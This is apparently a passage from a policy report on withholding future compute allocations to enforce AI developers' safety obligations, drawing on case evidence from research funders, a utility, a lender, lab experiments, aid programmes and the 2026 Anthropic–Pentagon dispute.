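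NIH made submitting papers compulsory in 2008, but did not systematically use continuing awards to enforce the rule until 2013. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* warned that, for budget years beginning on or after 1 July 2013, the agency would stop processing a continuing award if papers from that award were missing. According to University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance*, NIH later wrote that such lapses had delayed about 20 per cent of continuing awards.

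Compliance rose from 75 to 82 per cent, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (2014), which summarises a report in *Nature*. The share of papers missing from the archive therefore fell by more than a quarter.

Scientists began to respond before NIH had delayed any awards. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reported that they approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, compared with an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12. Many of the May manuscripts must have been old papers, since NIH had estimated in 2009 that its grants produced about 80,000 papers a year, or 6,700 a month. The lasting increase was smaller. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* gives monthly averages of 5,158 submissions in 2012, 7,931 in 2013 and 7,057 in 2014, so the archive was still receiving 37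 per cent more papers in 2014 than before the threat. Some of that increase may reflect growth in research.

NIH also made compliance easier in the same period. It improved the online tool that scientists used to link papers to grants, which made compliance easier to track, according to *Progress Reports and the Public Access Policy* (2013) from NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes. Universities also got a database that listed their missing papers. Levett's *Helping Principal Investigators Comply with the NIH Public Access Policy* reports that librarians at George Washington University used it to help scientists submit their papers, and that compliance rose from 73 to 92 per cent in four months. The librarians started this work because they knew the consequences of non-compliance, so the threat probably contributed to the rise, but nobody can say how much.

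Making the policy compulsory had a much bigger effect than the later delays, without any systematic withholding. NIH collected only 19 per cent of the papers it wanted while the policy was voluntary, from May 2005 to December 2007, and 56 per cent in the first five months after it became compulsory, according to the Federal Register (2009). Many scientists evidently needed only a clear duty and some reminders. Those who still hadn't complied by 2012 were probably harder to persuade, which may be why the delays added only another seven percentage points.

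NIH also has no instalment left to withhold from a scientist whose paper comes out after the last year of a grant's funding, just as the invented company has none left to lose after its second gate. NIH doesn't consider compliance when it evaluates new applications, according to *NIH Policy on Public Access*, a guide from the Medical University of South Carolina.

### The Wellcome Trust

The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, closed this gap by holding back money at the end. It had required open access since 2006, but in March 2012 only 55 per cent of papers complied. In June of that year it announced three sanctions, which infoDOCKET's *Wellcome Trust Strengthens Its Open Access Policy* (2012) lists:

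- Wellcome would withhold the last payment on a grant until the scientist's institution confirmed that all the papers complied.
- It would disregard non-compliant papers when judging a scientist's record in a later application.
- It would not activate a renewal or a new grant until the scientist's earlier Wellcome-funded papers complied.

Wellcome's last payment was worth about 10 per cent of the grant, according to Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists*. This resembles the escrowed allocation described earlier, with the loss of later grants as a second threat. Because Wellcome asked the university for confirmation, the university also had money at stake and a reason to press its scientists to comply.

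By April 2014, Wellcome had withheld 63 payments in a year and compliance had reached 69 per cent, Physics Today reports. Imperial College London cites notes from a March meeting that give 62 sanctions and 66 per cent compliance. If the 69 per cent figure is right, the share of papers that broke the rule fell by nearly a third, from 45 to 31 per cent. Neither account gives the number of grants that ended that year, so Wellcome may have withheld payment in most of the cases where it could have, or in only a small fraction of them.

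These scientists had little to gain by refusing. Wellcome paid the publisher's fee if the journal charged one, and otherwise authors could upload the paper themselves (Times Higher Education's *Low compliance with open-access rule criticised*). Yet after nearly two years of sanctions, almost a third of papers still did not comply with the rule. Some of the fault lay with publishers, and withholding scientists' grants does little to prevent publishers' mistakes. Information Today's *Wellcome Trust warns publishers over OA failings* reports that Wellcome and five other medical research institutions paid over £765,000 in fees for almost 400 articles from 2014–15 that never appeared in the archive.

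Compliance also depended on the local organisation. It was already 85 per cent at Wellcome's own Sanger Institute before the sanctions, according to Times Higher Education's *Wellcome Trust gets tough on open access*.

Neither funder kept a comparison group of scientists who faced no threat. The nearest substitute is a study by Larivière and Sugimoto of about 1.3 million papers subject to the open-access rules of 12 funders. They found that about 90 per cent of papers from NIH and Wellcome grants were free to read, compared with 23 per cent of those funded by Canada's social sciences research council, the lowest share among the 12 (infoDOCKET's *Do Authors Comply When Funders Enforce Open Access to Research* (2018)).

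That gap overstates the effect of withholding money. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* notes that funders with low compliance had less infrastructure as well as less enforcement, and that only NIH and Wellcome required authors or journals to deposit papers in a particular archive. Publishing habits also differ by discipline. The same study found compliance rising over time across the funders, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, so both agencies might have improved somewhat without sanctions. But an upward trend was not guaranteed. *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* found that the open share of that medical funder's papers was lower in 2017 than in 2014, though the difference disappeared in a comparison of two-year periods.

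Together, the two cases suggest that withholding money made some difference, but they don't show that it alone produced 90 per cent compliance.

### A utility that scored its contractors

The largest measured improvement was among contractors who maintain the power grid for Acea, which supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. Their duties were harder than submitting a paper. After several fatal accidents, Acea introduced a new inspection system in October 2007, in which its engineers marked each work site on up to 136 points of safety and quality. On 20 December it explained to contractors that their marks would count when they bid for future work.

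*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) analysed 8,974 inspections of 73 contractors over almost ten years. Contractors met about 25 per cent of the inspected standards before the announcement that their marks would count in auctions, more than 80 per cent by the time the marks first counted in 2010, and about 90 per cent after that. Average compliance on work-site safety rose from 31 per cent before the announcement to 75 per cent before the first such auction.

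Acea had previously awarded each contract to the lowest bidder. Under the new rule, a bidder's score was:

S = 0.75 × (discount from the maximum price) + 0.25 × (share of standards met)

The second term used inspections from the previous 12 months and gave some standards more weight than others. Suppose one contractor has met 90 per cent of its standards and another 50 per cent. The first contractor gets 0.1 more from its record, which equals 13.3 percentage points of discount. On a contract with a maximum price of €500,000, it can charge almost €67,000 more than its rival and still win.

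The contractors valued a good record. They could build one only by working for Acea, which inspected only its own contractors, so they competed harder for its jobs, and winning discounts initially rose by 6 to 7 percentage points compared with those at other utilities. Contractors also improved most on the standards that carried the most weight. This makes it less likely that they were only reacting to the arrival of inspectors, but it also shows that they concentrated on what Acea counted, much as LG AI Research did before its third review.

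A utility can check whether contractors have merely learned to please inspectors by looking at results that the inspectors don't mark. Acea's power cuts became less frequent and shorter relative to those of other Italian utilities. Its water business, which did not introduce the new system, showed no such improvement in leaks. These results are better evidence of real change than the inspection marks alone.

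The inspection study has only about two months of marks from before the announcement, and no comparable marks from other companies. Another weakness is that 36 of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement never bid again, though they left gradually and their earlier winning bids looked similar to those of the firms that stayed. The scoring rule lasted only from mid-2010 to mid-2011, because contractors opposed it and Acea's lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal. Compliance stayed high for years afterwards, when a good record no longer helped a firm win. By then, contractors had invested in better practices, and Acea had given inspectors the power to suspend work with serious problems. The prospect of future contracts therefore explains the initial rise in compliance better than it explains compliance over the whole decade.

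Contract penalties could hardly have caused the rise, because Italian courts were so slow that Acea never enforced them. This might somewhat encourage a ministry that doubts it could win a lawsuit over a skipped safety test.

### Borrowers who could earn a cheaper loan

None of these three cases involved a randomly assigned threat. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment that came close, run by a South African lender in 2003. The lender offered loans to about 58,000 former customers with good repayment records, and 4,348 of them borrowed. A typical loan was 1,000 rand, then about $150, for four months.

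After borrowers had completed all the paperwork, the branch manager told some of them that their low interest rate would also apply to any further loans in the next year if they kept up their payments. The others got the low rate only for their current loan. Because the offer was assigned at random and nobody knew about it when deciding whether to borrow, any difference in repayment should come from the offer itself, not from more reliable people choosing a better deal.

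Borrowers with the offer did 13 to 21 per cent better than the average on three measures of default. One measure was the share of accounts sent to collection, which lenders usually do after three months of missed payments. The average share was 12 per cent, and the offer reduced it by about 2.5 percentage points.

The reward was modest. The discount averaged 3.5 percentage points a month, which would save at most 140 rand ($21) on another typical loan. Only a little over half of borrowers normally returned within a year. Each further percentage point off the future monthly rate cut default by about 4 per cent, although this estimate was statistically clear on only one of the three measures. Larger future benefits probably deter more breaches, but the experiment can't show what a reward of thousands of dollars would do.

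Both groups already had reasons to repay. The lender reported defaulters to credit bureaus, took some to court and gave reliable customers larger loans. The experiment therefore measured only the added effect of offering a better future loan, and that effect is probably smaller than the effect of the whole lending relationship. Its borrowers had also repaid before, and first-time customers defaulted about twice as often as repeat ones. The first two of the three waves randomized the offer by branch rather than by individual, so the result is less precise than one from 4,348 independent cases.

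Most of the borrowers who would have defaulted without the prospect of a cheaper loan defaulted anyway. Some presumably had no money, and a cheaper loan next year couldn't help them pay this month. Similarly, a future compute allocation couldn't help a developer that lacks the staff to run a difficult safety test now.

### What happens when players expect another round

Laboratory experiments can directly vary the chance that players will interact again. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 decisions. In the experiments, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. After every round, chance decided whether the same pair played again, and both players knew the odds.

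On a common scale, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. If the other player will cooperate until the first defection and never again after it, continued cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round, and defecting is worth 1 + g. Cooperation pays if:

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

This is the earlier condition for open-ended renewal when compliance guarantees renewal and a breach rules it out. The invented company gains $30 million by skipping its tests and gets $50 million from each allocation, so g is 0.6 and δ must be at least 0.375.

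The table gives estimated rates of cooperation in the first round when g and ℓ are both 0.5. At those values, the condition requires δ to be at least one third. A "game" is a whole relationship with one partner, after which the participant starts again with another.

| Participant's experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
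| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In laboratory participants' first game, the chance of another round hardly affected how much they cooperated. By their fifteenth, raising that chance from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent quadrupled cooperation. This is a problem for a compute programme, because a developer and a ministry are usually in their first relationship of this kind and can't practise beforehand. A company with lawyers and financial analysts may work out the value of future rounds faster than a laboratory participant, but the data can't confirm that.

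Meeting the condition was also far from enough to ensure cooperation. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when the condition was met, compared with 14 per cent when it wasn't. One reason a player may still defect is distrust of the partner. If the partner is equally likely to cooperate until the first defection or to defect every time, cooperating is the better choice only when δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). If the invented company would lose $30 million by complying when the ministry then broke its promise of renewal, ℓ is also 0.6, and the required chance of continuing rises from 0.375 to 0.55. Even when this stricter condition held, only 56 per cent cooperated by the seventh game, so a ministry should probably aim well above the minimum.

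In these experiments, each player always saw what the other had done. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) studied games in which players saw only an imperfect signal of each other's actions, and found more cooperation when the signal was more accurate. A ministry that can't directly observe what a developer does should therefore expect less cooperation than the table suggests.

Experiments with a known last round support the worry about final instalments. Experienced players often cooperate early and then stop near the end. Several studies found more cooperation when the end was uncertain, though one experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no difference on average.

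### How the cases compare

To make the changes comparable, the last column of the next table gives the percentage fall in the share of papers, standards, loans or decisions that broke the rule. For example, Acea's contractors failed 75 per cent of inspected standards before the announcement and 10 per cent later, a fall of 87 per cent. Only the lending and laboratory figures come from experiments, so the others also include the effects of whatever else changed.

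| Case | Benefit at risk | Ease of checking | Recipient's alternatives | Automatic sanction? | Fall in breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Next year's funding, until the papers are in | High: each paper has an archive number | Few in the middle of a project | Largely | 28% |
| Wellcome | Last 10% of the grant, and later grants | High, but publishers cause some lapses | Other funders for later work | Partly: institutions had to confirm compliance | 31% |
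| Acea | A quarter of the score in later auctions | Moderate: random visits by teams of engineers | Other utilities' contracts | Yes, by formula | 87% |
| South African lender | About 3.5 points off monthly interest for a year | High: the lender sees each payment | Other expensive lenders | Yes, under the terms of the offer | 13–21% |
| Laboratory games | The partner's future cooperation | Complete | None within the game | No, the partner decides | 27% in the first game, 76% in the fifteenth |

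The size of the benefit does not by itself explain the ranking. NIH held back a whole year's money over a paper that takes little work to submit, yet compliance rose less than at Acea, where the benefit was only an advantage in bidding. The starting points differed, since three-quarters of NIH's papers already complied. But Acea also inspected far more intensively, averaging 14 inspections per contract, and repeatedly told each firm its current score. Andreyanov and colleagues think that measured performance and repeated dealings make each other more effective. This fits the earlier calculation, in which better detection widened the renewal gap without extra compute.

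### Do these results carry over to AI developers?

The result should apply almost unchanged to university teams on public supercomputers, because they are so similar to NIH's grant holders. They need the next award and have little to gain from a breach, and Argonne already blocks new projects over late reports in much the same way.

Acea is the better guide for a national start-up without its own cluster, because Acea's contractors were commercial firms with safety duties and Acea was the largest buyer in their market. A state that controls the only large cluster open to a start-up has a similar position, at least until the start-up finds an investor. The ministry would also need something to inspect. It could visit at random to check who has access to the weights, whether the company keeps its logs, and whether staff follow the agreed procedure before a release. Like checks for helmets and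 warning signs, these are simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous, which may take weeks of testing and still give the wrong answer.

These cases provide little evidence about how a frontier company such as Anthropic would respond, since it has little need of public compute. The South African borrowers responded to a discount worth $21, but the typical borrower earned less than $500 a month. An equivalent incentive for a company of Anthropic's size would be far larger than most public programmes could offer.

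The small number of developers creates a different problem. Wellcome could regard an increase of 14 percentage points as progress because each extra paper was useful by itself, but a ministry with five developers may care more about whether any of them breaks a rule. If each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is 83 per cent. If withholding compute reduced each developer's chance of a breach by 30 per cent, about as much as at NIH and Wellcome, the chance of at least one would still be 69 per cent. A reduction as large as Acea's would lower it to 18 per cent, which would be a good result for most obligations but not for one whose breach could cause a disaster.

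With few developers, the ministry can examine each one closely, but refusing an allocation does more damage, because excluding one of five removes a fifth of the programme. NIH could delay thousands of grants under a routine rule, whereas other funders have made threats they did not carry out.

### Obligations that resemble submitting a paper

A missing paper, like a late report at a supercomputing centre, is easy to notice, and a grantee can correct it with almost no effort or expense. NIH could therefore delay the next payment instead of cancelling it, and release the money once the paper arrived. *Open Access Mandates* (Poynder, 2012) quotes NIH as saying that it generally gives grantees a chance to correct a lapse before it takes action.

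Developers have several similar duties, such as submitting a final report on how they used their GPU-hours, a description of the training data, the cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights, and the results file from a test they have already run. In each case, the ministry knows what it should receive and when, so it can hold the next instalment until the item arrives. NIH's experience suggests that the ministry should also provide a simple form and a list of what is missing, since scientists blamed their lapses on a lack of time, a frustrating submission process and confusing journal rules.

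Publishing the weights is only partly similar to what the scientists did, because it may cost the company $100 million. The scientists gave up nothing comparable, so their compliance is a poor predictor of whether a company would comply.

Running a safety test properly is more like Acea's site work, because someone has to inspect the work itself and not just the paperwork. Withholding compute can help if inspections are frequent and the ministry learns of a failure before the company releases the model.

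Incident reporting is much harder to enforce than other paperwork. The ministry can usually find evidence of a missing paper in a journal, but it has nothing to look for when only the company knows about an incident. Penalties based on the number of reported incidents would also encourage companies to report fewer, which strengthens the earlier case for penalising only a failure to report.

Securing the weights and not releasing a dangerous model are the obligations least like submitting a paper. NIH could wait a few months for a late paper and still get everything it wanted, but nobody can recall leaked weights.

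## Will the state carry out the threat and keep its promise?

A ministry that uses future compute as leverage has to convince companies that it will refuse the next allocation after a breach and deliver it after compliance. In the basic example, the prospect of losing one further allocation deters breaches worth up to about $22.5 million. If officials carried out the threat only half as often, that figure would fall to about $11 million. It would also fall to about $11 million if they punished breaches as before but supplied companies that comply only half as often. If both rates were halved, it would be less than $6 million.

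### Why officials keep supplying a company that has failed

Once the ministry has paid for half a project, refusing to support the rest may be against its interest. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank whose borrowers each need one unit of capital to start. A good project finishes after one period. A poor one needs a second unit, and the bank can't tell which kind it has until it has spent the first. Suppose a poor project eventually returns 1.3 units. It loses money overall because it costs two, but once the first unit is spent, the bank can spend one more and get 1.3 back, so it continues. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this, so they apply.

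These borrowers are slow rather than dishonest, but an official faces the same calculation when a company has skipped its tests and its model would still be useful. A ministry may find it even harder than a bank to cut off support, because a bank counts only its own return, while a government usually also counts the company's gains. Dewatripont and Maskin show that this makes continuing more attractive. They also trace the problem to funders that always have more capital available, as a ministry with 5 million GPU-hours in escrow does. Legal penalties may not help much either, because a government that needs the entrepreneur to finish the project is unlikely to jail her.

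They propose dividing the capital between two lenders. Suppose a finished model would earn its funders $80 million in licence fees, and the second instalment of compute costs $28 million. The first funder's engineers can help the company, and raising the chance of success to *a* costs 50*a*² million dollars. A single funder would choose an 80 per cent chance of success. It would expect $64 million in fees and spend $32 million on engineers, leaving $32 million, which is enough to justify the second instalment.

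Now suppose a separate agency holds the second instalment and can't see how much the first funder has helped:

- If the agency expects an 80 per cent chance of success, it needs $35 million of the fees to break even. That leaves $45 million for the first funder, which would then provide only enough help for a 45 per cent chance.
- Anticipating this, the agency asks for $62 million. The first funder would keep $18 million and reduce its help until the chance was 18 per cent.
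- At those odds, even the whole $80 million would not repay the agency, so it refuses, and the company can predict this from the start.

The arrangement works because it makes continuing less profitable. It would fail if a minister could order both agencies to cooperate. It also stops good projects that are slow, and Dewatripont and Maskin warn that divided lending overemphasizes quick returns. A company that needs two years to build a valuable model could lose its compute halfway through without breaking any rule.

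### Funders that paid anyway

Aid donors have had this problem for decades. In a structural adjustment programme, a government receives money in return for economic reforms, and the donor can withhold later payments if the reforms don't happen. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, analysed about 200 of these programmes and found that donors' payments did not depend on recipients' reform efforts. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006), he calls this evidence preliminary but explains why one would expect it.

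Donors typically commit money to a country first and decide later whether to pay it out. By then they have no other use for the money, so withholding it seems to achieve nothing. An agency that doesn't spend its budget may also get a smaller one next year. In many country departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, as much as 40 per cent of the year's payments went out in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the Sida staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well their past projects had performed. Companies that sell goods and advice to aid projects also press for the projects to continue.

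Officials running a compute programme could easily develop the same habits. If they report how many GPU-hours they supplied, they will want to supply them, and idle chips are visible and embarrassing. If they let a company pass a gate it should have failed, nobody outside the ministry may notice.

Some aid conditions did work. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* finds that recipients generally broke conditions without penalty, but that donors' recommendations proved credible in Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana, partly because people who lost from the reforms were compensated. A ministry could similarly pay for a company's safety tests. The company would then gain less by skipping them, so a weaker threat would be enough.

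American rules on clinical trials show that a penalty can exist in law for years and hardly ever be used. Since 2007, the sponsors of many drug and device trials have had to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. Federal agencies that fund trials are supposed to check for the results before they release the rest of a grant or award a new one. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had reported 41 per cent of 4,209 trials on time, and 64 per cent at all. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021.

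NIH, which delayed thousands of grants over missing papers, was much less strict about missing trial results. In 2022, the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials that NIH had funded or run. Researchers had posted the results of 37 late or not at all, and NIH had continued to fund new research by some of those researchers. The difference probably has more to do with procedure than with the size of the penalty. NIH had made the check on papers a routine step in processing the next year's award, so officials didn't have to decide whether to punish anyone.

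### What a developer can believe about next year

A developer that meets every condition may still not get its next allocation, because the government may have lost an election or changed its plans by then. Ministries often can't guarantee future support. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies from committing money before Congress has appropriated it. South Korea reserved the right to adjust or suspend support for its national AI teams. When critics asked whether the ministry had designed the competition badly, vice minister Ryu Je-myung replied that no expert could have predicted a year like 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. His answer is a fair defence of changing the plan, but it also gives developers a reason to expect further changes.

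A cancellation payment would preserve some of the incentive to comply. If there is an even chance that the next government will close the programme, the largest gain from a breach that the programme can deter falls from $22.5 million to about $11 million. If the contract guaranteed $25 million to any company with a clean record when the programme closed, that figure would rise to about $17 million, because a company caught in a breach would lose the payment too. The ministry would have to set the money aside in advance, and a new government would resent paying for a programme it didn't want.

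### Demands that have nothing to do with compute

Officials who control renewal can also use it for other purposes. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example of pressure through government contracts, although the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, not its supplier of compute.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted that the model be available for all lawful uses. In its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the wider terms. It refused, and on 3 March he determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk. This chronology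 comes from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon says it can't depend on a product whose maker restricts how the armed forces may use it. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the department's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons. Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, and that the law was meant for hostile foreign actors.

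The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns a company's conduct, not its motives. It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement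 of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

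The comparison with compute is imperfect because the Pentagon's demand concerned its own use of the product, which any customer may negotiate. If a ministry refused compute for medical research unless the developer lifted its limits on military use, the demand would have much less to do with the purpose of the award. But the case shows how quickly officials can act and how long a company may wait for a court. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and the first final ruling in its favour came almost six months after the designation. At $7.5 million a month, a wait that long for compute would cost the invented company about $45 million.

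Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that trains its only model on a state cluster would probably give in.

### What American law allows

American law gives a developer no general right to another allocation. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university didn't owe a hearing to a teacher whose one-year contract it had not renewed, because nothing entitled him to a second year. A compute programme that promised renewal to every company that met its conditions might create such an entitlement, and would then probably have to give a company a hearing before refusing to renew its allocation.

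The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits a government's power to end a contract in retaliation for criticism. The Supreme Court held this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish collector who lost his contract after criticising a Kansas county's officials. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a contracting party outweigh the contractor's. The Court expressly left open whether first-time bidders have the same protection, so a developer that must compete afresh each year may have a weaker claim than one with a renewable award.

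Courts also limit the conditions a government can attach to its support. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required organisations receiving federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from those that control a recipient's speech outside it. On that reasoning, a ministry could require safety tests for models trained on its chips, but probably could not require a developer to endorse the government's AI policy. The legality of other conditions is less clear. According to *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026), the Trump administration uses federal contracts to enforce its employment policies, and this has avoided further court scrutiny for now.

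Procedural rights may not help much when officials have already made up their minds. Anthropic argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated any such failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision. If that reasoning stands, a ministry that skipped a hearing could defend itself by arguing that the hearing would not have changed its mind.

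### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies make refusal more likely, while others protect a developer that has complied. A few strengthen one promise but weaken the other.

| Remedy | Threat to refuse | Promise to supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sanction | Much stronger | Little effect | Also punishes harmless mistakes |
| Published criteria | Stronger | Stronger | Developers aim at the criteria |
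| Independent decision-maker | Stronger | Stronger | Less democratic control |
| Compute committed in advance | Weaker if no one else can use it | Much stronger | Ties up machines |
| Several eligible recipients | Much stronger | Weaker if they compete for one award | Smaller awards, or more machines |
| Graduated reductions | More likely to be used | Little effect | Each penalty deters less |
| Appeal | Slower | Stronger | Delay and staff time |

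Automatic sanctions suit obligations with deadlines, such as Argonne's reports. For a safety test, no sanction can apply until someone judges whether the company ran the test properly.

That person should not be responsible for the success of the half-built model. Similarly, *The political economy of multilateral aid funds* (2016) argues that aid recipients have more reason to improve their governance if donors delegate spending decisions to an international fund, because individual donors can then no longer follow their own preferences. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* models a different approach, in which the donor pays a charge on the aid it disburses and therefore pays out less for the same level of reform. A finance ministry could similarly cut the compute programme's budget whenever officials supplied a company that had failed its gate, though this would also tempt officials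 to record fewer failures.

Committing compute in advance reassures the company, but it can also make the threat to withhold that compute less credible. The aid donors had this problem because their committed money had no other use. Suppose the ministry has already paid for 5 million GPU-hours that only one company can use. If the company fails its gate but its model would still be worth $35 million to the public, refusing the compute loses that $35 million. If another company could instead use the same hours to build a model worth $40 million, the ministry gains $5 million by refusing the first.

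Svensson's remedy relies on this effect. A donor would commit money to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance, so that paying a country that hadn't reformed would leave less for a better performer. Comparing recipients would also help the donor recognise bad luck that affected them all. In a compute programme, for instance, a shortage of qualified testers might make every company late. Svensson acknowledges that recipients might collude, and that managers in aid agencies might resist losing their discretion. He suggests distributing only part of the aid this way to limit the drawbacks of competition.

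Ranking developers would recreate the problem that Motif had in South Korea, where a team could follow the rules and still lose its compute. A ministry can avoid this by guaranteeing an instalment to every company that passes and letting companies compete only for hours that another has forfeited. A company that could gain those hours then has a reason to accuse the one that holds them, so it should have no part in deciding whether they are forfeited.

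Reductions are easier to carry out if they leave the project intact. The ministry could delay an instalment by four months instead of cancelling it, and let others use the machines in the meantime. At $7.5 million a month, the delay would cost the company $30 million, as much as it gained by skipping its tests, and the public would still get the model. Officials would find this much easier to defend than abandoning a project halfway through. A delay would not work for a company that could rent chips while it waited, or for one whose model was too dangerous to finish.

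### How quickly should the ministry refuse?

A quick refusal limits how much compute reaches a company that has broken the rules, but it leaves less time to find mistakes. Suppose a programme reviews 100 companies, ten of which have skipped their tests. A quick check flags nine of those ten and nine of the 90 that ran theirs. Half of the 18 flagged companies have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the check is right 90 per cent of the time.

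The table compares four ways of dealing with the 18 flagged companies. It assumes that each company uses 1,200 chips, that an eight-week appeal gets every case right, and that a two-week appeal wrongly rejects one honest company. Delay costs each honest company $7.5 million a month.

| Procedure | Compute used by flagged companies in breach ($ million) | Cost of delay to honest companies ($ million) | Honest companies refused |
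|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once, with no appeal | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Suspend during a two-week appeal | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| Suspend during an eight-week appeal | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Keep supplying during an eight-week appeal | 81 | 0 | 0 |

Continuing to supply compute during an appeal makes sense when the alleged breach is a missing report. If the company may be about to release a dangerous model, the ministry should suspend the supply first and hear the appeal quickly. If the company wins, the ministry can give it the machine time it missed, which reduces the harm but doesn't recover the lost weeks.

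Appeals can also make the threat stronger. In the open-ended example, even a company with a clean record has a 10 per cent chance of losing its place each year for other reasons. If the quick check also wrongly excluded a tenth of honest companies, a place in the programme would be worth $185 million instead of $263 million. The ministry could then deter breaches worth up to about $120 million, assuming it refused every company that the check flagged. An appeal that cleared all the honest companies would raise that figure to $192 million without catching any more breaches, because companies would have more to lose by cheating. Even if the appeal also let off two of the nine guilty companies, the threat would deter breaches worth up to about $149 million.
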